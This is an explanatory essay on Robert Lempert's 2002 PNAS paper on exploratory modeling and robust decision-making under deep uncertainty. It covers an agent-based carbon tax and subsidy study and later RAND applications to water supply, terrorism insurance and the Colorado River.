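# Robert Lempert's 2002 PNAS Paper on Decision Methods for Complex Systems

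## The problem the paper addressed and the answer it gave, 1982 to 2002

Robert Lempert's *A New Decision Sciences for Complex Systems* is a short paper about how to choose a policy when the available models cannot predict the outcome. It appeared in May 2002 in a supplement to the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Lempert trained as a physicist and works on policy at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute in California. He argues that models of complex systems (systems of many interacting parts, such as an economy or a climate) contain much useful information, but often not the kind that traditional decision analysis needs. He proposes running such a model many times under different assumptions and comparing policies across all the runs. He calls this approach Computer-Assisted Reasoning and demonstrates it on climate change, particularly the role of technology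 policy in cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

Behind the paper lay an argument that had gone on inside RAND for most of two decades.

### The quarrel over combat simulations

In the early 1980s RAND was working hard on computer simulations of combat, which were supposed to help the military decide what weapons to buy and how to use them. Some of the staff doubted that the simulations were worth much. Then, in April 1982, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet to take them back. The ships needed weeks to reach the South Atlantic, and everyone knew in detail what forces each side had. The skeptics challenged the modelers to run their models and predict how the battle would go. The modelers declined, explaining that their models were only for "insight". "It wasn't entirely clear what that ..." Lempert remarks in Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert* (2018), a profile of him.

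Lempert joined RAND in the mid-1980s, so he knows the story second-hand. The modelers have a month in the profile and two months in another of his tellings, but the difference doesn't affect his later argument. The skeptics were right to ask why anybody should trust a model's insights if nobody trusts its predictions.

The unease was still present when Hodges and Pyles (1990) complained that policy analysis in many fields had "fallen into stereotyped problem formulations and analytical approaches", and singled out its treatment of uncertainty. Their RAND report, *Onward Through the Fog*, was written for the US Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

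Steven Bankes, a colleague of Lempert's at RAND, addressed this problem in 1993 by distinguishing two uses of a model. A consolidative model combines everything known about a system in one piece of software. Once analysts have validated it against reality, they can use it in place of the real system, as engineers use a good structural model of a bridge. Analysts use an exploratory model to work out what would follow from each of many sets of assumptions, without treating any set as the best estimate or the model as a substitute for the real system. Bankes intended this practice, which he called exploratory modeling, for cases where data are missing, theories compete, or the future is uncertain.

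The skeptics of 1982 had judged the combat simulations as consolidative models. The simulations failed by that standard, but they might still have been useful as exploratory models. Even without forecasting the campaign, they could have shown how a given mix of ships would fare if Argentina's anti-ship missiles worked much better than expected, which is what happened.

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2015) matched Bankes's two kinds of model to two kinds of reasoning in *A New Decision Science for Complex Systems*, a talk looking back on the 2002 paper. An analyst can deduce what will happen from a validated model, but reasons inductively with an exploratory one. The analyst looks over many runs, guesses at a pattern ("this policy only fails when oil is cheap"), and then looks for runs that contradict it.

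Lempert turned to these ideas at a 1991 meeting at the Santa Fe Institute, a center for the study of complex systems in New Mexico, which Bankes also attended. He told Scientia that with the existing quantitative tools, analysts had to assume more than they could know about the climate problem. He realized that progress did not depend on best estimates and that a computer could instead test a policy against a million different assumptions.

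### Agent-based models and the 2001 symposium

The Santa Fe connection matters because the 2002 paper belongs to complexity science as much as to policy analysis. Researchers who study complex social systems often use agent-based models, which simulate many different actors following rules and interacting, and the behavior of the whole system emerges from these interactions. *Generative AI for climate governance and acceptability-constrained policy design* (2026) contrasts this bottom-up method with equation-based models, which simulate changes in the system's totals from the top down. An equation-based model might treat sales of solar panels as a smooth function of price. An agent-based model would simulate thousands of households, some rich, some cautious, some watching what their neighbors do, and add up their purchases to get total sales. Lempert had worked with an agent-based model for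 *Carrots and Sticks for New Technology*, a study of carbon taxes and technology incentives.

Such a model is more realistic than the equations in some ways, but this also makes it harder to use. Each run produces one history, and that history changes if the analyst changes how much the households copy each other. There may be no good evidence on how much real households do this.

In October 2001 the National Academy of Sciences held a Sackler symposium on agent-based modeling, "Adaptive Agents, Intelligence, and Emergent Human Organization". Lempert's paper appeared in the supplement of papers from the symposium. Lempert wrote the introduction to the session on using these models as simulators for organizations and public policy, in which he discussed why agent-based models had influenced policy so little. He argued that they are most useful where reliable prediction is impossible, but that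 simulations are usually used in decisions to make predictions.

Bankes makes the case more generally in a companion paper, "Tools and Techniques for Developing Policies for Complex and Uncertain Systems". He describes complex adaptive systems as ones that no model simpler than the system itself can predict in detail. A policy that does well on the analyst's best-estimate model may therefore do badly in the world, and Bankes concludes that policy analysis with agent-based models needs a different approach to decision theory. Lempert adds a named procedure and applies it to a policy problem.

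### What standard decision analysis asks for

The rule that Lempert and Bankes wanted to get away from is the maximization of expected utility. The analyst lists the available strategies and the possible futures, gives each future $j$ a probability $p_j$, and gives each pairing of a strategy $i$ with a future $j$ a value $u_{ij}$. The rule is to choose the strategy with the largest probability-weighted average:

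$$\max_i \sum_j p_j\, u_{ij}$$

Suppose a school committee is planning next summer's fair. It can use the lawn, book the hall, or rent a tent. The table shows each strategy's takings and regret in dollars. Regret is the difference between a strategy's result in a given future and the result of the best available strategy in that future.

| Plan | Takings if dry | Takings if wet | Regret if dry | Regret if wet |
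|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Hall | 600 | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Tent | 850 | 450 | 150 | 150 |

One member puts the chance of rain at 20 percent. She prefers the lawn, which by her estimate is worth 820 on average, compared with 770 for the tent and 600 for the hall. Another member puts the chance at 70 percent. He prefers the hall, which by his estimate is worth 600, compared with 570 for the tent and 370 for the lawn. Both have calculated correctly. The tent is neither member's first choice, but it is worth only 50 less than the lawn by her estimate and only 30 less than the hall by his. Rain or shine, it falls short of the best plan by no more than 150.

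Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how probable the key inputs are, and nothing settles the question. The quarrel over a real fair would not qualify, because old weather records would settle it. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) gives nearly the same definition. An earlier version in Lempert and Schlesinger's *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* (2000) also covers doubt about the loss function, the scale on which the parties rate outcomes as good or bad. For example, people who agree on every fact about the climate may still disagree about how much a lost coral reef matters.

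The idea of judging a choice by its regret is old. Bankes, in *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, an article written after the symposium, takes it from the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed around 1950 that one should pick the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. With the symbols above, the regret of strategy $i$ in future $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \max_k u_{kj} - u_{ij}$$

where $k$ runs over all the strategies on offer. The measure has a practical advantage over raw performance. Some futures are bad for everybody, and a strategy that does poorly there may still be the best to be had. Regret counts only the part of the damage that a different choice would have avoided.

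### The argument and the proposal

Lempert's case begins with a mismatch between models of complex systems, which produce many possible paths, and the expected-utility rule, which requires a single probability distribution that everybody accepts. Lempert and Schlesinger write that analysts usually get this distribution by asking experts. A panel might put a 50 percent chance on a climate sensitivity of 2.5°C (roughly, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide) and 25 percent each on 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The analysts then combine these figures with the odds of high or low emissions and calculate which policy does best on average.

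The experts, however, have well-documented biases in making such estimates, and often there is little evidence besides their judgment. The number of things to estimate also grows quickly when the question involves a society. Lempert and Schlesinger cite forecasts of what it would cost the United States to meet its 1997 Kyoto commitments on emissions. Some studies put the cost as high as 3 percent of GDP, and others found a slight gain. The forecasts looked barely a decade ahead, and they differed largely because they used different but plausible assumptions about fuel prices, technical progress and the competence of government programs. An agent-based model also includes rules for how each kind of actor behaves, and the expected-utility calculation requires a probability for each of those rules and a judgment about how they vary together.

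Under the proposal, the analyst stops looking for a single distribution and instead builds an ensemble, a large collection of model runs that can be analyzed together. For Lempert and Schlesinger, each member of the ensemble pairs one guess about how the world works with one strategy for influencing it. The analyst then asks "what actions should we take, given that we cannot predict the future?" instead of "what is likely to happen?"

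Their answer is to look for a robust strategy, one that performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures. They calculate each strategy's expected regret under several sets of probabilities, rival models and value scales, and have a computer search for strategies whose expected regret is never large compared with that of the alternatives. Lempert and Schlesinger acknowledge a debt to Savage and to the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people facing hard problems "satisfice", or settle for an option that does well enough.

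Lempert wants strategies to be adaptive as well as robust because there may be no fixed plan that does tolerably well in every future. An adaptive strategy has rules for changing course in response to specified observations. The school committee, for example, could put down a deposit on the tent and wait until the morning of the fair to decide. Lempert and Schlesinger take the components of such a strategy from scenario planning: shaping actions, which try to influence which future arrives; hedging actions, which limit the damage if a bad one does; and signposts, which are measurable trends or events that trigger a planned change.

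Adaptive strategies are hard to handle with traditional optimization because they depend on feedback, and most optimization techniques restrict the feedbacks a model may contain. Exploratory modeling avoids this difficulty by only running the model forward and searching the stored results afterwards. An analyst who sees that strategy A beats strategy B in some futures and loses badly in others can guess that a mixture of the two would perform acceptably in all of them, then test the mixture by running it through the ensemble.

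The remaining part of the proposal is that back-and-forth between a person's guess and the computer's test, and Bankes gives the clearest example. A carmaker was choosing among six possible new vehicle programs, a billion-dollar investment that might decide the company's future. A standard chart showed Program 2 with the best return, but it relied on a forecast of consumer taste, exchange rates and oil prices over seven to twelve years, and nobody who disagreed with the forecast accepted the result. Each program had supporters with their own argument for it, such as that the company must innovate boldly or fall behind, or that it must not damage a brand that had taken years to build.

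Bankes's team used software called the Computer Assisted Reasoning system, a name it shared with Lempert's approach. They joined the separate models of the engineering, marketing and finance departments into one scenario generator and mapped each program's regret across a range of production costs and sales volumes. A map was green where its program was the best of the six, and other colors showed how far it fell behind the best. No program was green everywhere, but people from different departments began pointing at the maps and arguing about particular patches, such as a red region just on the pessimistic side of the standard forecast.

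As Bankes describes the method, when a plan survives every future tried so far, the computer and the people both search for a harsher future that might defeat it. When no plan survives, they build new plans from pieces of the old ones. The ensemble may be infinite in principle, but any conclusion about it rests on a finite sample, so the search for counterexamples takes the place of proof in a deductive argument. Bankes, who developed the software, reports that the carmaker had better conversations, but this doesn't show that it chose a better car.

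### Does unpredictability make probabilities useless?

Ranking policies by expected utility requires some basis for assigning probabilities, and a system's complexity is only one possible reason for lacking one. The case for a new decision science seems to rest on the inference that if nobody can predict a system, nobody can rank policies for it by expected utility. Taken literally, that doesn't follow. Nobody can predict where a roulette ball will land, but casinos make money from the expected values because they can inspect the wheel and have a long record of spins. Neither a mechanism to inspect nor a long record is available for a century of climate policy or a car that hasn't been built yet.

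Lempert and Schlesinger accept the Bayesian view that a probability expresses a degree of belief and can be meaningful for a single event. They note that some statisticians think probability has no meaning for events that happen only once, but write, "This is not our criticism." They object to building one optimum policy on such probabilities, for two reasons. First, society has many actors with different beliefs, some of whom will pick whatever probabilities favor the policy they already want. Second, an optimum can be brittle, because the recommended hedge against a climate catastrophe often depends heavily on guesses about how large and how likely the catastrophe is.

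A Bayesian would answer the point about disagreement by averaging the competing views. If future $j$ has probability $p_j^{(k)}$ under view $k$, and view $k$ has weight $w_k$, the combined probability is $\sum_k w_k\, p_j^{(k)}$, and the expected-utility rule works as before. If the two school committee members' views get equal weight, the chance of rain is 45 percent, and the tent is worth 670, the hall 600 and the lawn 595. Ordinary decision analysis alone therefore leads to the tent, which is the robust option.

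But somebody has to set the weights. If the member who expects sunshine gets nine-tenths of the weight, the chance of rain drops to 25 percent and the lawn wins again, by 775 to 750. A committee that could not agree about rain now has to agree on how much each member's opinion counts, and everyone can see which weights favor which plan. Bankes expected this problem at the carmaker, where he thought people would skew their estimates, knowingly or not, until the calculation gave the "correct" result. He also called it a "pragmatic impossibility" to get a probability distribution over so many variables from the people involved. This argument is strong for committees, companies and legislatures, but much weaker for a single decision-maker with settled beliefs and no one to persuade.

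The complaint about brittleness is weaker as an objection to probability itself. Careful analysts already vary their assumptions and report how the answer changes. Exploratory modeling does this on a far larger scale, then looks for a strategy that holds up across those assumptions. Lempert and Schlesinger place their work within a "cost-benefit, Bayesian-decision-analysis framework", and note that where credible distributions exist, analysts can apply them to the ensemble and compute expected values in the usual way. Bankes says plainly in his symposium paper that the limits he describes are practical and that no theorem overturns statistics. The "new decision sciences" of Lempert's title are therefore less of a break with the old ones than the phrase suggests.

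The two approaches sometimes give the same advice. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* applied both a full probabilistic analysis and Robust Decision Making, RAND's later name for the method that grew out of this work, to an investment at the Port of Los Angeles, and the recommendations were similar. The probabilistic analysis started from the best scientific estimates and calculated the expected savings. The robust analysis first worked out the conditions in which the investment would pay, then how probable those conditions would have to be to justify it, and only then turned to the evidence. The school committee could do the same. On its figures, the lawn is the best plan if the chance of rain is below 30 percent, the tent if it is between 30 and 62.5 percent, and the hall if it is higher. The members would still have to argue about the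 chance of rain, but only about which of these three ranges it falls in.

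## The climate-policy example, step by step

The demonstration in Lempert's 2002 paper draws on *Carrots and Sticks for New Technology*, which he published two years earlier with David Robalino, then also at RAND. They asked whether a government that taxes carbon should also subsidize low-emission technology. In their 2015 talk, Lempert and colleagues presented the study as a template for drawing policy advice from exploratory models.

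In standard economic theory, a government that has set a carbon tax correctly has no reason to subsidize clean technology as well. The tax makes every emitter pay for the harm it does and leaves each one to find the cheapest way to cut emissions. If a factory still doesn't buy solar panels, the panels aren't worth their cost, and a subsidy would only pay the factory to make a bad purchase. Governments like subsidies anyway because they are popular. The Clinton administration planned to begin meeting its Kyoto commitments with tax credits and voluntary measures, although earlier technology programs had a mixed record.

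But the standard answer assumes that the market has no other failures. Somebody who buys solar panels early helps later buyers in two ways. Manufacturers get better with practice, so the price falls, and other people find out whether the panels work. Nobody pays the early buyer for either benefit, so too few people buy early. A subsidy could correct this, but whether it is worth its cost depends on how fast prices fall, how information spreads and how much buyers differ. In 2000 the parties to the climate debate had very different expectations about factors like these.

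### The simulated economy

Each agent in the model is a producer that needs energy. Together the agents make up the economies of two regions, the rich countries of the OECD and the rest of the world. Each period, an agent chooses one of three energy technologies and then decides how much energy to use. The high-emission technology stands for coal plants, the medium-emission one for natural gas, and the low-emission one for renewables, biomass or new nuclear power.

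An agent chooses the technology with the highest expected utility over the equipment's lifetime. In simplified notation,

$$U = P^{\alpha}\, C^{\alpha-1} - \lambda\,(V_P + V_C)$$

where $P$ is the performance the agent expects, $C$ is the expected cost, and $V_P$ and $V_C$ measure how unsure it is of each. An agent with $\alpha$ near 1 cares mostly about performance, and one with $\alpha$ near 0 mostly about cost. A high $\lambda$ means that the agent dislikes risk. Both numbers vary from agent to agent, so some are natural early adopters and others hold out for coal.

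Agents learn about a technology by using it or by asking a random sample of other agents. They learn less from agents unlike themselves, since a technology that suits a large firm may not suit a small one. Costs follow a learning curve:

$$C_t = C_0\, N_t^{-\beta}$$

Here $C_0$ is the cost of the first unit, $N_t$ is the number of units adopted so far, and $\beta$ sets how quickly experience lowers the cost. If $\beta$ is 0.2, every doubling of $N_t$ cuts the cost by 13 percent.

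Adoption therefore encourages more adoption, because each new user lowers the cost for the next one and adds to what the others know. Chance also matters, since a few bad early experiences can hold back a good technology for years. Two runs with identical inputs can end differently, so Robalino and Lempert had to compare policies by their average results over repeated runs.

### Finding 1,611 plausible futures

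Robalino and Lempert reported more than 40 parameters, but only 15 appear in their table of the values that varied. Lempert later gave the number as 30. For most of the uncertain parameters, the two researchers had at best a range of values, and they saw no good basis for assigning probabilities within it.

The researchers narrowed the possibilities by comparing the model with data. A set of inputs had to reproduce the market shares of the three technologies in 1995, along with that period's carbon emissions and energy use per unit of output. It also couldn't let any technology go from 1 percent of the market to 50 percent in less than 20 years, a limit that still allowed faster growth than energy technologies have had historically. The researchers found 1,611 acceptable sets using a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps the best candidates found so far, combines and alters them, and tests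 the results.

The search also ruled out worlds where agents had nearly the same expectations of new technologies and worlds where agents hardly cared about cost, because neither kind reproduced the 1995 market. Worlds that combined very fast learning with steep cost declines also violated the constraints.

Across the 1,611 futures, emissions in 2045 averaged about 18 billion tons of carbon a year and ranged from 3 billion to 92 billion. The low-emission technology's market share ranged from zero to 100 percent. Robalino and Lempert defend this spread by arguing that, unless history is completely determined, even a perfect model of the past would have to be able to generate many pasts, including the real one, and many futures. Their argument is a good reason to expect some spread, but it doesn't show that this spread has the right width, since much of it comes from ignorance about the inputs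 and not from chance.

The accepted sets also matched the data only loosely. The high-emission technology's share in 1995 averaged 70 percent across them but ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Only the low-emission share had a narrow range, from 0 to 9 percent. Lempert later wrote that every future reproduced the observed history from 1950 to 2000, but the 2000 paper describes a much weaker test, consisting of a check against 1995 data and a limit on the speed of diffusion.

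### A tax and a subsidy that change course

Both policies are adaptive strategies. The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises 5 percent a year. If world economic growth falls below zero, the tax drops back to $100 and starts climbing again, a crude way to represent how voters push taxes down in a recession. The government also holds the tax back if it exceeds the damage from additional emissions.

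The subsidy pays 40 percent of the cost of the low-emission technology. The technology's market share is the signpost for success or failure. The subsidy ends permanently if the share passes 50 percent, which counts as success, or is below 20 percent after 15 years, which counts as failure.

The paper's starting costs and emission rates make it possible to work out what an agent would pay at the outset, in dollars per gigajoule of energy:

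| Technology | No policy | Tax | Tax and subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-emission | 9.00 | 12.80 | 12.80 |
| Medium-emission | 8.00 | 10.30 | 10.30 |
| Low-emission | 19.00 | 19.10 | 11.50 |

At the initial tax, the low-emission technology still costs far more than gas. If no technology's cost changed, the tax would have to reach $500 a ton before the low-emission technology matched gas, which would take 33 years at 5 percent a year. With the subsidy, a tax of $155 would be enough, and it would reach that level in nine years. An agent that cares more about performance than cost might switch much sooner, and its purchase would start the learning that leads other agents to switch.

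### Where each policy wins

Robalino and Lempert compared three strategies: the tax alone, the subsidy alone, and the two combined. They couldn't examine every combination of inputs, so they used a regression to find the inputs that most affected whether the low-emission technology would have over 20 percent of the market in 2045. They chose four: how steeply the technology's cost falls with use, how many other agents each agent consults, how much agents dislike risk, and how much agents' preferences differ. They added a fifth, the damage from climate change. They then ran the strategies over a grid of values for these five inputs, holding the others at their averages, and calculated each strategy's regret in the present value of world GDP from 1995 to 2045.

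They found no case in which the subsidy alone was a viable response, so the main comparison was between the tax alone and the tax and subsidy together. In one set of results, with moderate cost declines, moderate learning and moderate damages, the tax alone was better if all the agents had the same preferences. As preferences became more varied, the combination quickly became the better choice, although beyond a certain point further variety made no difference. Average preferences were the same throughout. A model with one representative buyer would have missed the effect, because it comes from the few enthusiasts whose early purchases help everyone else.

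Agents' attitudes to risk had a less obvious effect. When agents don't mind risk, the technology tends to spread even without a subsidy, and a subsidy speeds it up cheaply. When they are very averse to risk, a little bad news can stall the technology, and a subsidy is expensive but may be what gets it started. At moderate levels of risk aversion, the tax alone did relatively better.

Other slices gave much the same result. The tax alone was best in what Robalino and Lempert call the classical limit, where agents are alike and neither learning nor scale matters much, and low climate damages also favored it. Elsewhere the combination usually had lower regret. It also made GDP less variable in those cases, because with more early adopters the outcome depended less on who happened to try the technology first.

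In *Combining the Carrot and the Stick*, a short summary of the study, Lempert, Bernstein and Robalino rest the case for combining a carbon tax with subsidies on three conditions. Policymakers must have at least modest expectations that new technology will make emission cuts cheaper, some buyers must be keener than others to adopt it, and early purchases must bring broad benefits to society. They treat the carbon tax as a stand-in for tradable emission permits, and suggest that a government may not need to introduce the permits and the subsidies at the same time.

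### Odds in place of a forecast

A government still has to choose a policy without knowing which of these worlds it is in. Robalino and Lempert asked what probabilities would make someone prefer one policy to the other, rather than estimating how likely each world is.

They combined the four inputs about agents and technology into one index with six steps, from a classical world to a strongly non-classical one, and used three levels of climate damage. They could then chart the better policy for any pair of beliefs about the index and the damage. The paper's text and caption are inconsistent about which way the axes run, but in both the short summary and Lempert's later retelling, the combined policy becomes more favorable as non-classical effects and serious damages become more likely.

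The reported answer is that a policymaker should prefer the combination at odds of about 1 to 2 that the side benefits of early adoption are important, or a probability of one-third. A simplified calculation that leaves out climate damage shows where such a threshold comes from. Let $p$ be the probability that the side benefits are important, $g$ the combination's average advantage if they are, and $l$ its average disadvantage if they aren't. The combination has the higher expected value when

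$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l$$

A threshold of one-third means that $g$ is twice $l$, so failing to provide a useful subsidy does about twice as much harm as providing an unnecessary one. A skeptic who thinks the side benefits are probably unimportant could therefore still support the subsidy as a hedge, and two people with quite different forecasts could vote for the same policy.

However, $g$ is an average in which the analysts chose to give equal weight to all five non-classical steps of the index. Suppose, with invented figures, that the combination's advantage on those steps is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that its disadvantage in the classical world is 1.5. Equal weights make the average advantage 3 and the threshold 1 to 2. Putting half the weight on the mildest step and splitting the rest evenly among the other four lowers the average to 2.25 and raises the threshold to 2 to 3. The backward question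 spares policymakers from agreeing on the probability of the classical world, but the chart still depends on the relative probabilities the analysts assigned to the other five steps.

The index also changes its four ingredients together, so the chart leaves out, for example, a world with steep cost declines but identical buyers. The chart's low-damage case, a 0.3 percent loss of GDP from a doubling of carbon dioxide, uses a damage exponent of 1, while the average exponent across the 1,611 futures was 0.5. The higher exponent probably biases the chart toward the combination, which does better as damages grow.

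### How far the result can be trusted

Some of the evidence for real side benefits is good. Robalino and Lempert found that a $\beta$ of 0.1 justified the subsidy if agents were varied and risk-averse, and researchers had estimated a value six times as high for natural gas turbines. Robalino and Lempert also used levels of risk aversion consistent with studies of health insurance. However, they had no comparable data on how buyers learn from one another, and they conceded that their random sampling was "almost certainly a poor representation" of real networks. The case that the combination suits the real world therefore rests partly on plausible guesses.

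Robalino and Lempert searched more narrowly for policies than for futures. They looked for the best tax and the best subsidy in a single future, with every input at its average, and then combined the two. They report that this made little difference in preliminary tests, but they never compared the combination with a steeper tax or one that rises faster when technology stalls. Regret depends on which strategies are compared, so the study shows that adding this subsidy to this tax often helps, but not whether a better tax alone would have done as well.

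The result also depends on the shape of the damage function. An earlier version of the model tied climate damage to each year's emissions instead of to the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere, and the combination did relatively less well. Accumulated carbon dioxide is the more realistic basis, but varying the inputs of a finished model would not have revealed this sensitivity.

For their last and most serious test, Robalino and Lempert used a genetic algorithm to search the full range of inputs, including those they had previously held at their averages, for futures in which the tax alone beat the combination. The algorithm examined about 5,000 points. Apart from the region they already knew about, it found three kinds of exception: worlds with no learning, worlds with little learning and identical preferences, and worlds in which the cost of energy has no effect on economic growth.

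The first two lie close to the classical limit, so they mostly confirm the pattern. The third is more interesting because, if higher energy prices don't slow growth, the tax costs the economy nothing, while the government still has to pay for the subsidy and gets less in return from cheaper technology. Robalino and Lempert could easily have missed this in the earlier steps because they had chosen which inputs to study by their effect on the technology's market share, and an input with little effect on market share can still change which policy is better.

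Lempert later wrote that the search ran for most of the time the authors spent writing and found no plausible counterexamples. He may have regarded all three exceptions as implausible, or as part of the region where the tax was already known to be the better policy. But the 2000 paper's plausible range for the effect of energy costs on growth starts at zero, so the earlier account is safer to rely on.

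The 5,000 points also could not cover every possibility, since giving each of 15 inputs just a high and a low value makes 32,768 combinations. A genetic algorithm does much better than a random sample of the same size because it concentrates on promising areas, but Robalino and Lempert say it cannot guarantee that there are no counter-examples. At some points, usually where switching technologies was cheap, they couldn't tell which policy was better because results varied so much from run to run.

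Other researchers would have trouble repeating the search. The CoMSES catalog of computational models and the publications that use them lists Lempert's 2002 paper with the note "Model code not found". The 2000 paper includes the main equations and most of the input ranges, so someone could build a similar model, but it would be hard to reproduce the original exactly.

### The same uncertainty in another model

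Cai and Sanstad (2015) observed in *Model uncertainty and energy technology policy* that modelers still had not agreed on whether climate policy itself makes technology cheaper. Some energy models treat technical progress as independent of policy, while others let policy affect it. Cai and Sanstad asked how quickly a government should cut emissions if it doesn't know which kind of model is right.

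They used a simpler model than Robalino and Lempert's, with no agents, in which society minimizes the combined cost of cutting emissions and suffering climate damage. One number, $\kappa$, sets how much society learns from making cuts. At 0 it learns nothing from them, and at 1 it learns at the full assumed rate. Writing $A$ for a schedule of emission cuts and $R(A,\kappa)$ for its regret at a given $\kappa$, they solved

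$$\min_A \max_{\kappa} R(A,\kappa)$$

which is Savage's rule of making the largest regret as small as possible. The resulting schedule ran roughly midway between the schedules that would be best at the two extremes. Had they simply prepared for the worst outcome, they would have planned as if nobody learned anything.

Cai and Sanstad also used the ordinary method of minimizing expected cost, treating every value of $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the basic version of the model, this gave almost the same schedule as the regret rule. When they made learning ten or a hundred times stronger, the regret rule led to smaller cuts than the expected-cost rule did. Replacing the equal probabilities with others changed the comparison again, and in one case the regret rule led to larger cuts.

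They were choosing a schedule of cuts, not choosing between a tax and a subsidy, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the case for combining the two. The results do bear on when a new decision rule is worth the effort. Dropping the probabilities changed almost nothing where learning had little effect on costs, but where the effect was large, the choice of rule affected how much to cut.

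## How the proposal became a working method, and the objections to it

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Bankes and the RAND economist Steven Popper applied the 2002 paper's approach to the much larger question of how people should choose policies today when the effects will last a century. Their test case was sustainable development, and a group of RAND experts stood in for the parties to the debate.

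They sorted the parts of the problem into four categories, abbreviated XLRM. X stands for the uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, L for the policy levers they can use, R for the relationships that connect actions to results (usually a simulation), and M for the measures by which people judge those results. They used four measures because the parties disagreed about values as well as facts. One measure covered only human development in the rich North, while another covered the whole world and its environment.

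Policies that fixed the level of effort in advance, from staying the course to a crash program, all did badly in some futures. The researchers then tried a ten-year milestone for environmental performance, with yearly adjustments to reach it. That policy also did badly in some futures, so they let the government relax the effort when costs rose too high. The revised policy did well by all four measures over a wide range of futures. The researchers then asked the experts to invent surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the policy against those. It still did badly in a few futures, and for these they worked out what a government would be betting on if it chose not to hedge.

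Lempert and colleagues say the book makes no policy recommendations, since the analysis had too little detail and too few real participants. This first book-length demonstration of the method used a modified version of Wonderland, an equation-based model without agents, for its simulation.

### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

Robust Decision Making (RDM) turned this search into a set procedure. The parties to a decision first agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then test each plan against many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. The parties weigh the cost of fixing those weaknesses against the benefit, revise the plan, and repeat the process.

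*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the method worked at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on large increases in groundwater use and recycling and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 futures. In 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate, which the agency counted as failure. Three of six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: a drop in rainfall of 10 percent or more, a drop of 3 percent or more in the rain that soaks into the aquifers, and larger-than-expected climate effects on imported water.

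Scenario discovery is the step that finds such combinations. A common algorithm for it, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box around all the runs and trims thin slices off the sides, each time choosing the cut that most raises the share of failures among the runs left inside. Analysts judge the box by its density (the share of runs inside it that are failures) and its coverage (the share of all failures that it contains). If a plan fails in 50 of 200 runs, and a box holds 40 runs, of which 30 are failures, the box's density is 75 percent and its coverage is 60 percent. Further trimming usually raises density and lowers coverage. Analysts also want the box to depend on only two or three inputs, so that people can discuss it.

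The agency then considered an adaptive version of its plan, in which it would take the same first steps but check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it passed a threshold. This change alone cut the failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which reduced the failures to 25.

### Terrorism insurance

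After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which promised to compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks if they insured against attacks of every size. When the act came up for renewal in 2007, Congress wanted to know whether it saved taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money.

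RAND's analysts ran a model with 17 uncertain parameters over thousands of combinations of values. A firm that advises insurers supplied estimates of the likelihood of attacks, which the analysts then varied. They had little idea how generous a future Congress would be to uninsured owners, so they varied the share of losses it would cover from none to all. Using scenario discovery, they found that two parameters determined whether the act saved money: Congress's generosity and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of 2001.

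Insurance Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007) explains that the act moves some of the risk of the largest attacks to the government, which lets insurers pay for more of the damage from smaller ones. Without the act, more of that damage is uninsured, and Congress may have to pay for it. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. Lempert and colleagues say the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation.

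Lempert and colleagues present this as a victory over prediction-based analysis, which they say could not represent uncertainty about future Congresses. That claim is too strong, because an ordinary decision analyst could have put a probability distribution on Congress's generosity and would probably have found the same thing. The RAND analysts' contribution was to include an awkward variable that the others had set to zero.

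Dixon, Lempert and colleagues (2007) found in *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* that keeping the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act was better than letting it expire when attacks were conventional, but that the act did not deal effectively with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. LaTourrette and Clancy (2014) found in *The Impact on Federal Spending of Allowing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to Expire* that the government would pay less without the program if losses exceeded about $50 billion.

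Lempert and colleagues recall in their 2015 talk that a supporter of renewal cited the study on the Senate floor and that opponents called it "insidious". Congress renewed the act. It may have done so without the study, but people on both sides evidently thought the study could change votes.

### The Colorado River, "complicated (but not complex)"

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the river's largest dams, and the seven states that share the water began a study that used RDM to look for weaknesses in the river's management over the next 50 years. The analysts combined about 1,000 climate projections with several projections of demand and of future managers' behavior to make 24,000 futures. They judged each strategy by 26 measures, covering water supply, energy, the economy, recreation and the environment. The participants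 met in dozens of workshops over two years.

Two features of the river's flow explained most of the failures: its 50-year average and its driest eight-year period. The lower states were in trouble if the average fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and some eight-year stretch averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The historical record already contained similar conditions. In response, the analysts tested adaptive strategies, in which a simulated manager tracked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the last five years of flow. Whenever these fell below set thresholds, the manager started the next conservation, reuse or desalination project on a list.

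The bureau has stayed interested. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) treats this study as the start of the bureau's work with methods for deep uncertainty. University of Colorado Boulder's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin* describes later research that uses a many-objective version of RDM and could help with new operating guidelines due by 2026.

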